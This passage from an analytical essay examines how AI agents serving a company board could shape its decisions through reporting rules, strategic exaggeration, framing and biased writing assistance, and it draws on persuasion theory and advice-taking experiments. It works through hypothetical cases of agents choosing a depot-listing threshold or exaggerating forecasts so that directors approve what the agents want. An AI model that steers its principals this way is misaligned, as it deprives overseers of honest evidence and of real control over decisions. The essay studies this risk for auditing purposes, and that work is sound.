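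The kind of decision also matters. The owner could spend any amount, but a board voting on a depot closure can only approve or reject it. *Accept or Reject* models such yes-or-no decisions about projects. The agent recommends some fairly bad projects along with enough good ones that accepting its recommendations is worthwhile, and the more biased it is, the more bad projects the principal accepts. If she has no information of her own, asking the agent leads to the same result as letting it decide, so a board in that position could vote on every depot without changing any outcome.

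Delegation also does not help measure drift. An owner who followed Dessein's advice might get better decisions, but she would give up the approvals she had been using to judge the organization and would need another way to tell whether $b$ was still small.

### The prosecutor and the judge

An adviser has more scope to influence a yes-or-no decision if it can commit in advance to how it will gather and report information. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two kinds of mistake equally bad. The judge and prosecutor initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor decides which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but he must by law report everything he finds.

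The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with a partly informative investigation, which always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty and does so with probability 3/7 if the defendant is innocent.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The investigation incriminates all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that half of these 60 incriminating reports concern guilty people, and a 50% chance of guilt is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 defendants, even though she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

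The judge is right about 70 defendants: the 30 guilty ones she convicts and the 40 innocent ones she acquits. Without a report, she would have acquitted everyone and also been right about 70. The investigation replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions, so only the prosecutor benefits from it.

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve such problems with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the judge's belief in guilt, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the prosecutor's payoff at that belief. His payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. An investigation splits the judge's starting belief of 0.3 into several possible later beliefs, whose average must be 0.3. If there are two later beliefs, the prosecutor's expected payoff lies on the straight line between the corresponding points of the graph, directly above 0.3.

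The best split can be found from the graph's concave envelope, the lowest curve that never passes below the graph and never bends upward. Here the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, then stays flat. At the starting belief of 0.3 its height is 0.6, which is the best conviction rate he can get. The ends of the sloping line are the beliefs he should produce: 0 (certain innocence) 40% of the time, and 0.5 (an even chance of guilt) the other 60%. An adviser gains from persuasion exactly when the envelope lies above the graph at the starting belief.

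Persuasion by this method also tends to leave a pattern in the listener's confidence. She is certain she is right when she takes the action the adviser likes least, but usually close to choosing differently when she takes the one it wants. If a board is confident in every refusal and only barely convinced in every approval, it might want to know who designed its evidence, though narrow approvals can have innocent causes.

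### A board paper on the depots

The same reasoning applies to the freight company. Suppose the directors know from the accounts that four of the twelve depots are permanently losing their customers, but they don't know which. They want to close only those four, and they consider closing a sound depot exactly as bad as keeping a failing one. The agents have a cost target and want to close as many depots as possible. With no further information, each depot has a one in three chance of being among the four, so the directors keep all twelve.

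The agents now set a rule that the board paper will list every depot whose traffic has fallen by more than a certain percentage in a year. They choose the percentage before the year's figures arrive, and they apply the rule honestly. The directors know the rule and how many sound depots it will list.

| Depots listed if traffic fell by more than | Depots on the list | Of which failing | Depots the board closes | Right decisions |
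|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 of 12 |
| 5% | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 of 12 |
| 3% | 9 | 4 | 0 | 8 of 12 |

A threshold of 5% suits the agents best. Half of the listed depots are then failing, which leaves the directors exactly undecided about closing them all, and the example assumes that they follow the list. With one more sound depot on the list, they would refuse. Without that assumption, the agents could use a threshold that lists seven depots, which the directors would prefer to close.

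Every figure in this paper is true, and the directors draw the correct conclusion from it. They close eight depots and make the right decision about eight of the twelve, the same number they would have got right without the paper. With the 15% threshold, the same directors with the same wishes would have closed four.

A real board receives a series of reports, and the agents can also choose when to send them. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), which evaluates language models as persuaders, describes the theory of persuasion when the facts change over time. In this setting, the persuader's best policy can be to withhold information until the listener's belief reaches a certain point, then release it at random to keep her doing what the persuader wants for longer.

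### Who can commit

The prosecutor's power comes from being bound to report honestly. If he could report whatever he liked after seeing the evidence, he would always report guilt, so the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. The commitment raises his conviction rate from zero to 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating with a rational listener would give the sender more. The eight closures are thus the most the agents can get from directors who read the evidence correctly, but this limit would not protect directors who overrated the list.

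Both models apply to an organization that sets its own reporting rules, often within the same document. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that organizations often use contracts or reputation to commit to procedures for gathering information, as when a firm fixes in advance what it will look for in performance reviews. A threshold that software applies every quarter, and that nobody can change without leaving a record, comes close to the commitment they assume. The covering memo is closer to cheap talk. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark for the honesty of language models whose preferences differ from the user's, adopts the cheap-talk model because such advisers usually speak after seeing the facts and cannot commit to a reporting policy that an outsider has verified. Wolitzky likewise warns that the commitment assumption is often inappropriate.

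A sender's commitment to a reporting rule can be partial. Fréchette (2017) presented an experiment in which a sender announces a rule for reporting the colour of a ball, sees the colour, and may then secretly revise the report. With probability $\rho$ the receiver gets the report that the rule requires, and otherwise the revised one. When $\rho$ is 0 and nobody can verify the report, this is cheap talk, and when $\rho$ is 1 it is Bayesian persuasion.

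In the prosecutor example, this design has a sharp threshold. The prosecutor reports guilt whenever he is free to revise his report. The judge can believe an incriminating report only if innocent defendants receive one no more than 3/7 of the time, so the rule has to bind in at least 4/7 of cases. The prosecutor gets his full 60% conviction rate if the rule binds that often, and no convictions otherwise. Agents who could secretly override their reporting rule two times out of five would therefore do as well as they would under a rule that always binds.

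Fréchette, Alessandro Lizzeri and Jacopo Perego published the experiments in 2022. They reported that senders responded to commitment in the direction the theory predicts, but that some behaved much as if it made no difference whether the rule bound them. People may therefore use this power less than they could.

AI agents might make more use of this kind of persuasion. *Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five language models on 62 persuasion problems that theorists had already solved. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, matched the theory closely enough to pass. Some of the answers may have been in their training data, but models have improved a great deal since then. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) goes beyond short lists of signals by setting up the problem in ordinary language, with one model as sender and another as receiver. It uses methods from game theory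 to search for the prompts that serve each side best. An organization could use a similar search to find the reporting rule that would get the most approvals from a simulated board. Wording may add to the effect of the evidence, and *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) models it separately, as framing that can change beliefs in ways that rational updating would not.

Locking the reporting rules is a common safeguard, but it can backfire if the agents wrote the rules. It helps the owner in the spending example, where a binding promise of honesty would suit both sides. In the depot example, it allows the agents to get eight closures. Bringing the agents' aims closer to the board's may not help either, because Kamenica and Gentzkow find that closer preferences can lead the sender to reveal less information.

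The board can also commit to a rule in advance. *Information Bargaining* attributes the sender's advantage partly to its private information and partly to making the first proposal. Suppose the directors announce, before the agents choose a threshold, that they will close the listed depots only if at least 80% of them are failing. The agents can then list at most five, and the board gets eleven decisions right instead of eight. But the rule would be hard to keep. If the agents sent up a list on which 60% of the depots were failing, the directors would be tempted to close them anyway, and agents that expected them to give in would ignore the announcement.

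### A principal who knows the rule

Some would reply that these directors have no grounds for complaint, since they knew the rule, could have ignored the list, and made as many right decisions as they would have without it. In a single decision like this one, a rational person who understands where her evidence comes from can never expect to do worse by looking at it.

That is a reasonable defence of a prosecutor, whose job is not to serve the judge's interests, but agents that work for a board owe it more. The freight company's agents already had the traffic figures, and using a threshold of 15% would have required nothing extra. If they had written the paper that way, the directors would have made four more right decisions. The directors were no worse off than with no paper, but few boards would accept that standard from their staff.

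To understand a rule such as "traffic down by more than 5% in a year", a director also needs to know how many sound depots have a year like that. The agents may be the only ones who have worked this out, but the model assumes that the directors know it.

The reply is much stronger if the board picked the threshold itself after seeing what each threshold would catch. The directors might prefer the 5% list as a first warning and follow it up with site visits. The agents would then be carrying out the board's own decision about what it wanted to know.

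Whether anyone wronged the directors is a separate question from whether their vote is good evidence. Under the 5% rule they approve closing every failing depot and half of the others, so their approval raises the probability that a closure fits their wishes only from one third to one half. They are rational, they know the rule, and nobody has told them anything false, but the number of depots they vote to close still depends on a percentage that somebody else chose. An auditor could check for this by reissuing the paper with a threshold of 15% and asking the board to vote again, and the board would reject four of the eight closures.

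## How much decision makers defer to advice

The directors in the persuasion models give every report exactly the weight it deserves. Psychologists have measured how people use advice, and they mostly find that people follow it too little. This finding offers limited reassurance to a board whose papers come from AI agents, because the experiments leave out much of what makes a board depend on its staff.

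### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of this research uses a design called the judge-advisor system. A participant, the judge, first writes down an estimate of some quantity. She then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final estimate of her own, often with a bonus for accuracy. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that she moves:

$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

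Suppose a freight company director guesses that closing a depot would save 100,000 a year. The agents' paper estimates the saving at 160,000, and she settles on 130,000. She has moved 30,000 of the 60,000 between her guess and the paper's estimate, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the paper and 1 if she had adopted its figure.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 Israeli students for the dates of fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw each question again with another student's estimate, which a computer had picked at random. The mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. The advisers were about as accurate as the students they advised, so a weight near 0.5 would have been sensible. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best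 average weight was 0.44. The advice still cut the students' average error from 56 years to 45.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people discount advice in favour of their own view. In a 1997 experiment by Harvey and Fischer, which Yaniv summarizes, participants moved 20–30% of the way toward the advice. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but can only guess at the adviser's. Consistent with this, he also found that students who knew less history gave advice a weight of 0.33, compared with 0.20 for those who knew more.

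The broadest evidence comes from *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way from their initial estimate toward the advice (a weight of 0.39), though there were signs of publication bias that may have inflated this figure. The average was 32% when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. The age and gender of the person receiving the advice made no difference.

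Bailey and colleagues built on a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal that organized the many influences on advice-taking. People give more weight to advice from experts and to advice on hard questions. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* notes that they also use advice more when they have paid for it, even if free advice is just as good. An AI adviser's stated confidence matters too. For all these reasons, people would give more weight to advice from an expensive AI system that writes confidently about difficult subjects, whether or not the advice was right.

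People can also reach the same mean weight in different ways. Someone who ignores advice 70% of the time and adopts it outright the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, gave 89 people many similar judgments to make with a machine adviser, and found that most averaged their own judgments with the machine's. The directors on a board might not do this. If two of seven directors always adopt the agents' figures and the other five always ignore them, the mean weight is only 0.29, but those two directors can decide a close vote.

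### Whether discounting protects anyone

Discounting advice may be a sensible habit. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that people bring it into the laboratory from ordinary life, where trusting too much can do them serious harm.

It gives little protection against an adviser that expects it. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, work out what an adviser should recommend if it wants the final decision to land on a target $r$. In the simplest case, where the decision maker hears nobody else, starts from an estimate $i$ and gives advice a weight $w$, the answer is

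$$a = i + \frac{r-i}{w}.$$

An adviser that wanted the director to settle on 130 would therefore tell her 160 if she gave its advice a weight of 0.5, and 177 if she gave it a weight of 0.39. In Crawford and Sobel's model, she would allow for the exaggeration. Liu and Sinchaisri instead assume that she treats each recommendation as an honest but imprecise estimate, which is probably closer to how a busy director reads a board paper.

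Exaggeration works less well on people who know the subject. In a second experiment with 48 students, Yaniv varied how far the advice lay from each student's first estimate. The better-informed students gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 and distant advice only 0.17. The less-informed students gave nearby advice 0.44 and distant advice 0.49, so an adviser could have moved them further by making a more extreme claim.

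### Advice from algorithms

Research on algorithmic advice began with older statistical models, and its two best-known results seem to conflict. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 206 to 1,036 participants each. In the first, people played an admissions officer forecasting how well business students would do. Some watched a statistical model make fifteen forecasts and saw the true results. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus on ten more students. People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

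In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people preferred advice from algorithms. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and then all received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, while those who believed it came from other people gave it 0.30.

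The results are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had seen no forecasts also chose the model more often than the human. People seem willing to trust an algorithm until they see its mistakes, so a principal who never sees them may have no reason to stop trusting it.

National security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

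### Language models and professional users

In the September 2026 version of their paper, Liu and Sinchaisri describe the City Manager Game, which comes close to an official's work. Its 69 participants, who were on a university course, forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a city grant programme. They received advice under three labels: the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant, and a human expert.

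| Label on the advice | Weight fitted to all rounds together | Weight averaged person by person |
|---|---|---|
| City's AI system | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI assistant | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The city's AI system had the most influence by the first method, and the human expert had the most by the second. Rounds in which the advice was far from the first estimate count more in the fitted weights, and the margins of error for those weights overlap widely. The experimenters also wrote all the advice in advance, and the tasks differed between labels. The game therefore shows that people moved a long way toward advice from both the AI and the expert, but not that they defer more to AI than to experts.

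Studies of professionals also suggest that people often follow the wrong advice. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) describes experts, including radiologists, who reject accurate AI recommendations and accept mistaken ones. It cites a survey that found 56 papers from 2020 to 2023 in which people with AI assistance did worse than they could have done alone. The survey counted only papers that found harm, so the number does not show how common the problem is. AI systems have also become much more accurate since then.

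One reason for such failures is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without properly checking it against other evidence. Ji cites research showing that this can occur even when a person keeps formal authority over the decision. But according to Liu and Sinchaisri's review of field studies, managers and workers frequently depart from algorithmic recommendations.

It is hard to know when to depart from AI advice. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a finding that decision makers with private information weigh AI advice naively. For instance, a director who has just visited a depot might not ask whether the agents' forecast already reflects what she saw there. The paper also cites a more encouraging 2025 experiment, in which warnings helped people adjust AI forecasts for unusual cases.

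### Facts and values

In all these experiments, the adviser estimates something that has a true value. A principal's approval also depends on what she cares about, and deference on facts can reverse her vote without changing her values. A director might be willing to give up savings of up to 120 a year to keep a depot open. She will vote to keep it open if she thinks closing it would save 100, but will vote to close it once the agents' paper has raised her estimate to 130.

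There is less evidence on how much people defer to advice about values. Bailey and colleagues found that people moved 55% of the way toward a neutral adviser's opinion on subjective or uncertain questions, and 35% on objective ones. But the first category includes stock forecasts, so it measures deference under uncertainty at least as much as deference about values.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) tested a decision with a moral side, how much money to give to charity. Participants decided after talking to a language model, another person or nobody. They preferred the model's advice to the human advice, yet donations did not differ between the three groups. When the researchers asked the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. Either the participants resisted that view or, as the researchers' discussion suggests, the model did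 not express it in the conversations. If the model did not express it, the result is much less reassuring about a model that does argue for its view.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), by contrast, reports an experiment in which conversations with language models temporarily shifted people's value priorities toward personal concerns. When participants then wrote advice about a dilemma, their text was closer to what their own chatbot had told them about it than to what the same model had told someone else.

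In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (November 2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues separated an adviser's decision from its reasons. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for work. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma, and participants chose which they would rather ask.

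| What the adviser recommended | Reasons it gave | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| The option the participant's values favoured | The participant's own values | 31% |
| The option the participant's values favoured | A competing value | 29% |
| The opposite option | The participant's own values | 40% |

On this evidence, someone who valued friendship above achievement would most like to consult an adviser who argued that staying home was the better way to look after the friendship. This preference disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks. Participants also refused all three advisers more often as the AI's role grew, in 12% of cases when they would only consult one, 27% when it would draft a message for them, and 38% when it would act for them. People with stronger value priorities refused more often, though the difference was not significant when the adviser would act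 for them.

The study measured which advisers people wanted, not whether the advice changed their minds. Wanting to hear a contrary case in one's own terms is a good quality in a director. This preference also suggests that agents could get a board that cares about the regions to consider closing the depots by arguing that closures would best protect regional service.

### One adviser for years

Almost all the participants in these experiments received advice from an anonymous adviser, usually through a computer and often only once. By contrast, a board hears from the same agents every quarter, and the directors often have no view of their own before they read the agents' paper.

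The weight of advice cannot be calculated without a first estimate, and the main reason for discounting advice also disappears. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes discounting to people's confidence in their initial decision combined with low trust in the advice. A director who first learns about a depot's finances from the agents has no initial decision to be confident in. An initial opinion can be a strong anchor. Yaniv (2012) cites a finding that people who have one give other opinions about the same total weight whether they receive two, four or eight.

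Even a director who starts with a firm view and discounts heavily could end up close to the agents' position. Suppose the papers give the same figure every quarter, and she moves 39% of the remaining distance each time. After $n$ papers, the share of the original gap that remains is

$$(1-0.39)^n.$$

After four papers she has covered 86% of the distance, and after eight, or two years, 98%. With Yaniv's lower weight of 0.27, she would still have covered 92% after two years. The calculation is a warning that a modest weight can add up to a large shift, but real directors may well move less, because a careful reader would not count a repeated forecast as fresh evidence.

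Long experience could make a director either more careful with advice or less. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* describes evidence that judges evaluate advice more carefully as they gain experience, and are more likely to use it when it helps. But *Trust is a two way street* (2025) notes that people who trust an adviser tend to follow the advice without checking it carefully. Some of the executives in the Charter survey may do this.

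Learning from experience requires feedback. Dietvorst's participants saw the true result after each forecast, but a board that closes a depot never finds out how the depot would have done had it stayed open. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers gain a reputation quickly and may lose a good one more easily than they gain it. That should keep AI agents honest, or at least careful, but only if someone discovers their mistakes.

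### When deferring is sensible

A principal who follows her agents closely may simply be right to do so. The usual benchmark of 0.5 applies to an adviser who knows about as much as the judge, and AI agents that have read every depot's accounts know far more than a part-time director. If her estimates have a typical error of $s$ and theirs of $t$, and the errors are independent and average out to zero, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

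$$w^* = \frac{s^2}{s^2+t^2}.$$

If her typical error is 30 and the agents' is 10, she should give their advice a weight of 0.9, which would reduce her typical error to about 9. If she gave it a weight of 0.39, as the average experimental subject does, her error would be about 19, roughly twice as large. An auditor who treated a high weight as a sign of capture would therefore penalize her for good judgment.

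The auditor should worry if the weight on advice stays high when the advice gets worse. In the table, the director's own typical error is fixed at 30.

| Agents' typical error | Weight she should give | Her error at that weight | Her error if she stays at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 21 | 27 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 27 | 54 |

In the last row, the director would do much better to rely only on her own estimate. She might stay at 0.9 because she has stopped checking, or because nobody has told her that the forecasts have deteriorated. Only the first is her fault, but in both cases her approval no longer depends on whether the agents are right.

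One of Yaniv's experiments suggests that people are only slightly sensitive to the quality of individual pieces of advice. A computer gave 76 students advice that pointed toward the true date half the time and away from it the other half. They gave the helpful advice slightly more weight. Better-informed students gave advice close to their own estimates a weight of 0.33 when it was helpful and 0.29 when it was not. But less-informed students gave advice far from their own estimates more weight when it was misleading (0.34) than when it was helpful (0.29). Nobody told the students which advice was good, so the results show how poorly people judge the quality of advice unaided.

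An auditor could also check whether the weight directors give to advice depends on things unrelated to its accuracy. People gave the same advice, 163 pounds, about 50% more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it. If directors accept a forecast from the agents that they would have questioned from a regional manager with an equally good record, they are deferring because the forecast is labeled as coming from an AI.

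The agents' better data is a reason for the director to defer to them on depot traffic, but not on how much the regions should matter. The agents may help her see what her own values imply, but the data gives them no special authority over what those values should be. An auditor also cannot check whether she defers too much on that question by comparing the agents' advice with later events, because no traffic figure or set of accounts could prove the advice wrong.

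## Preferences that are formed when the question is asked

Psychologists have found that people often have no settled preference on a question until someone asks it, and then form one from whatever the question brings to mind. If a board works like this, the agents that word its choices help form its preferences rather than distort existing ones. An auditor could not measure how far the agents had moved the board, because there would be no earlier preference to compare with. The director who followed her agents' forecasts too closely, by contrast, already had wishes of her own, which bad advice could lead her to vote against.

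### The same outcome in two wordings

A frame is a way of presenting a choice that leaves its outcomes unchanged. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students faced the same choice described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of these students chose the certain option.

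If the two groups were alike, the wording decided the answer for at least half of the students. Up to half might have given the same answer with either wording.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by the starting point people count from. People told how many will be "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count gains, while people told how many will "die" tend to start from no deaths and count losses. Each further life adds less to the feeling of gain or loss than the one before it. Saving 200 people for certain therefore feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600, and 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths.

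Hundreds of studies have found the effect since then. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, reports that changes to the task alter the size of the effect but don't eliminate it. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested the effect on 1,697 American adults, using scenarios about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. He also varied how fully the text described each outcome. The table gives some of his wordings as they would appear in the original disease problem.

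| Certain option | Risky option | Choices of the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 200 saved | 1/3 chance all saved, 2/3 chance none saved | 24% |
| 400 die | 1/3 chance none die, 2/3 chance all die | 48% |
| 200 saved, 400 not saved | 1/3 chance all saved, 2/3 chance none saved | 25% |
| 200 do not die, 400 die | 1/3 chance none die, 2/3 chance all die | 35% |
| 200 saved | 2/3 chance none saved | 11% |
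| 400 die | 1/3 chance none die | 82% |

The top two rows repeat the 1981 comparison and show a gap about half as large. In the bottom two, a writer moves the share of people choosing the risky option from 11% to 82% by stating only the good half of one option and only the bad half of the other, without writing anything false.

Part of that movement may be sensible inference. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, so an incomplete description can change her beliefs about the outcome as well as how she sees it. The middle rows remove this ambiguity by giving both halves of every outcome. A gap of ten percentage points remains, although researchers had thought that complete descriptions eliminated the effect.

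### Bets, prices and anchors

People can also contradict themselves when the options stay the same and only the type of question changes. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 261 male undergraduates pairs of bets. One bet in each pair offered a likely but small win, and the other a larger but less likely one. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) quote one of the pairs: a 97% chance of winning $4 (otherwise losing $1), and a 31% chance of winning $16 (otherwise losing $1.50). The bets are worth about $3.85 and $3.93 on average.

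The students first chose between the bets and later put a price on each separately. Those who had chosen the safer bet often put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people name a price by starting from the amount to be won and adjusting downward, so the prize has the most influence on the price, whereas people choosing between two bets have no such natural starting point.

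People can be comfortable with such a contradiction. In an interview, one student chose three times a bet that would almost certainly win 400 points over one with an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. He then bid 400 points each time for the bet he had chosen, and between 500 and 650 for the one he had rejected. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said he was.

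A freight board might do the same with two rescue plans, one that would very probably save a few depots and one that would probably fail but might save them all. It could choose the safer plan in a straight vote, yet approve a bigger budget for the ambitious one if it considered each plan at a separate meeting. Agents that favoured the ambitious plan would then benefit from asking the board to set each budget separately and avoiding a direct comparison.

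In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described what they called coherent arbitrariness. As *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes it, drawing a person's attention to a number changes what she chooses, but for any given number her choices still follow the standard rules of consistency. A board paper that opened with a large cost figure could lower the value a director put on every depot. She would still rank the depots sensibly and pay more for two than for one, so an auditor who checked only whether her votes agreed with each other would find nothing wrong.

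### Neither ignorance nor indecision

Psychologists call a preference constructed if a person forms it while answering the question, instead of retrieving it from a settled ranking. This is different from ignorance, which facts can correct. When DeKay gave people both halves of every outcome, two groups who read the same facts in different wordings still chose differently.

A constructed preference is also different from indecision. An undecided director knows that she cannot rank two plans and, if pressed, might toss a coin. If the students in the 1981 experiment had been undecided, about half would have chosen each option under either wording. But a large majority chose one option under the first wording and the other option under the second. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people with a definite preference are normally unaware that a different frame exists or that it might have changed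 their minds. A director may therefore be completely sure of a constructed preference, and asking how sure she is will not identify it.

### The argument against approval

These findings support an argument against using approval to measure drift:

1. A principal's choices vary with the frame.
2. No frame is neutral.
3. The organization picks the frame.
4. So present endorsement reports the frame as well as the principal.

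There is strong evidence that choices vary with framing, but the effect is far from universal. Kühberger cites several meta-analyses that compared messages stressing the benefits of acting with messages stressing the harm of failing to act, and they found very small and mostly insignificant differences. Labelling ground beef "80% lean" makes it more attractive than labelling it "20% fat", but research that Kühberger cites suggests that such effects shrink or vanish once people have tried the product.

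Charles Plott, the economist from the flying club, used this kind of evidence to argue more generally that people do have stable preferences, which they discover through practice, incentives and feedback, and that their early answers are mistakes. If he is right, the board does have a baseline, which is what it would choose with enough experience.

One of Tversky and Kahneman's own problems fits Plott's view. They asked 150 students to make two choices about gambles at the same time, and 73% picked a combination that was $10 worse in every outcome than another they could have picked, which is recognizable as a mistake without a theory of value. When 86 other students saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

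Higher stakes and greater expertise help less than Plott's view suggests. In a version of the same problem with smaller sums, where one participant in ten played for real money, 60% still picked the worse combination. Tversky and Kahneman found the disease reversal among university faculty and physicians too. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found their reversals again among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, who were presumably experienced bettors.

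Plott's reply requires experience that board members rarely get. Someone who buys beef every week soon learns whether she likes it, but a director may vote on closing a region's depots once in her career, and what she later hears about the result comes from the agents, who choose how to frame it.

A critic could instead argue that a neutral frame is possible, and propose that every paper state both halves of every outcome. This is good practice, and in DeKay's data it cuts the gap from 24 points to 10. Some gap remains because a complete description can still be worded in different ways, and "not saved" seems to strike people as milder than "die". Some frames are still better than others. Adding up the gambles exposed an error that everyone recognised, so a paper that combines related decisions is better than one that splits them. But in the disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman say that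 comparing the two versions doesn't show people which preference to give up.

Whether the organization picks the frame depends partly on the board, since directors can restate a proposal in their own words. They are unlikely to do so if they don't know that the wording matters. It also depends on how broadly "frame" is defined. Kühberger separates frames that are logically equivalent from those that emphasize different aspects of an issue. A paper that presents the depots as a cost and one that presents them as a service to the regions differ in emphasis. A director who votes differently after reading the second may have remembered something she cares about, and it would be wrong to call her inconsistent.

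The conclusion therefore holds, with the emphasis on "as well as". When both halves of every outcome were stated, the wording decided at least a tenth of the choices, and perhaps not many more. The result of a six-to-one vote would stand even if two directors changed sides, while a single director could reverse a four-to-three vote. But all seven directors read the same paper, so its wording will probably move them in the same direction, if it moves them at all.

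### Writing with an AI system

Besides voting, principals write comments, letters and resolutions, increasingly with an AI system suggesting the next sentence. They may work out what they think as they write.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran the first large experiment on this, with 1,506 Americans. Each wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested ways to continue their text. The experimenters had secretly instructed it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. In any given sentence, people with an assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue the assistant's side. The opinions they wrote shifted toward that side by about half a standard deviation.

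Participants' own opinions moved less than their posts did. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction. The effect on the posts also appeared among people who spent four to six minutes writing, so haste does not explain all of it. Only 30% of those who disagreed with their assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 10% of those who agreed with it.

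The 2023 experiment did not measure what people thought before they began. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, and the second measured attitudes beforehand. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Those with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so new information cannot account for the whole effect.

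In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with the biased assistant moved toward its position, while those without it did not move. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote, or explaining it to others afterwards, did not reduce the shift. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

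Many people already have opinions about the death penalty, so the effect extends beyond questions they have never considered. But a shift of half a point would leave most people who hold a firm view on the same side as before. The experiments also used assistants that were deliberately given a strong bias. Opinions were measured soon after the writing, so the results do not show whether the change lasts.

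In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues studied how an AI assistant's suggestions influence people as they write. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. The writers often had not finished working out their own ideas when a suggestion appeared. They stopped to judge whether they agreed with it, and then built on it. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. This is close to watching people form a preference as they write, partly from what the assistant suggests.

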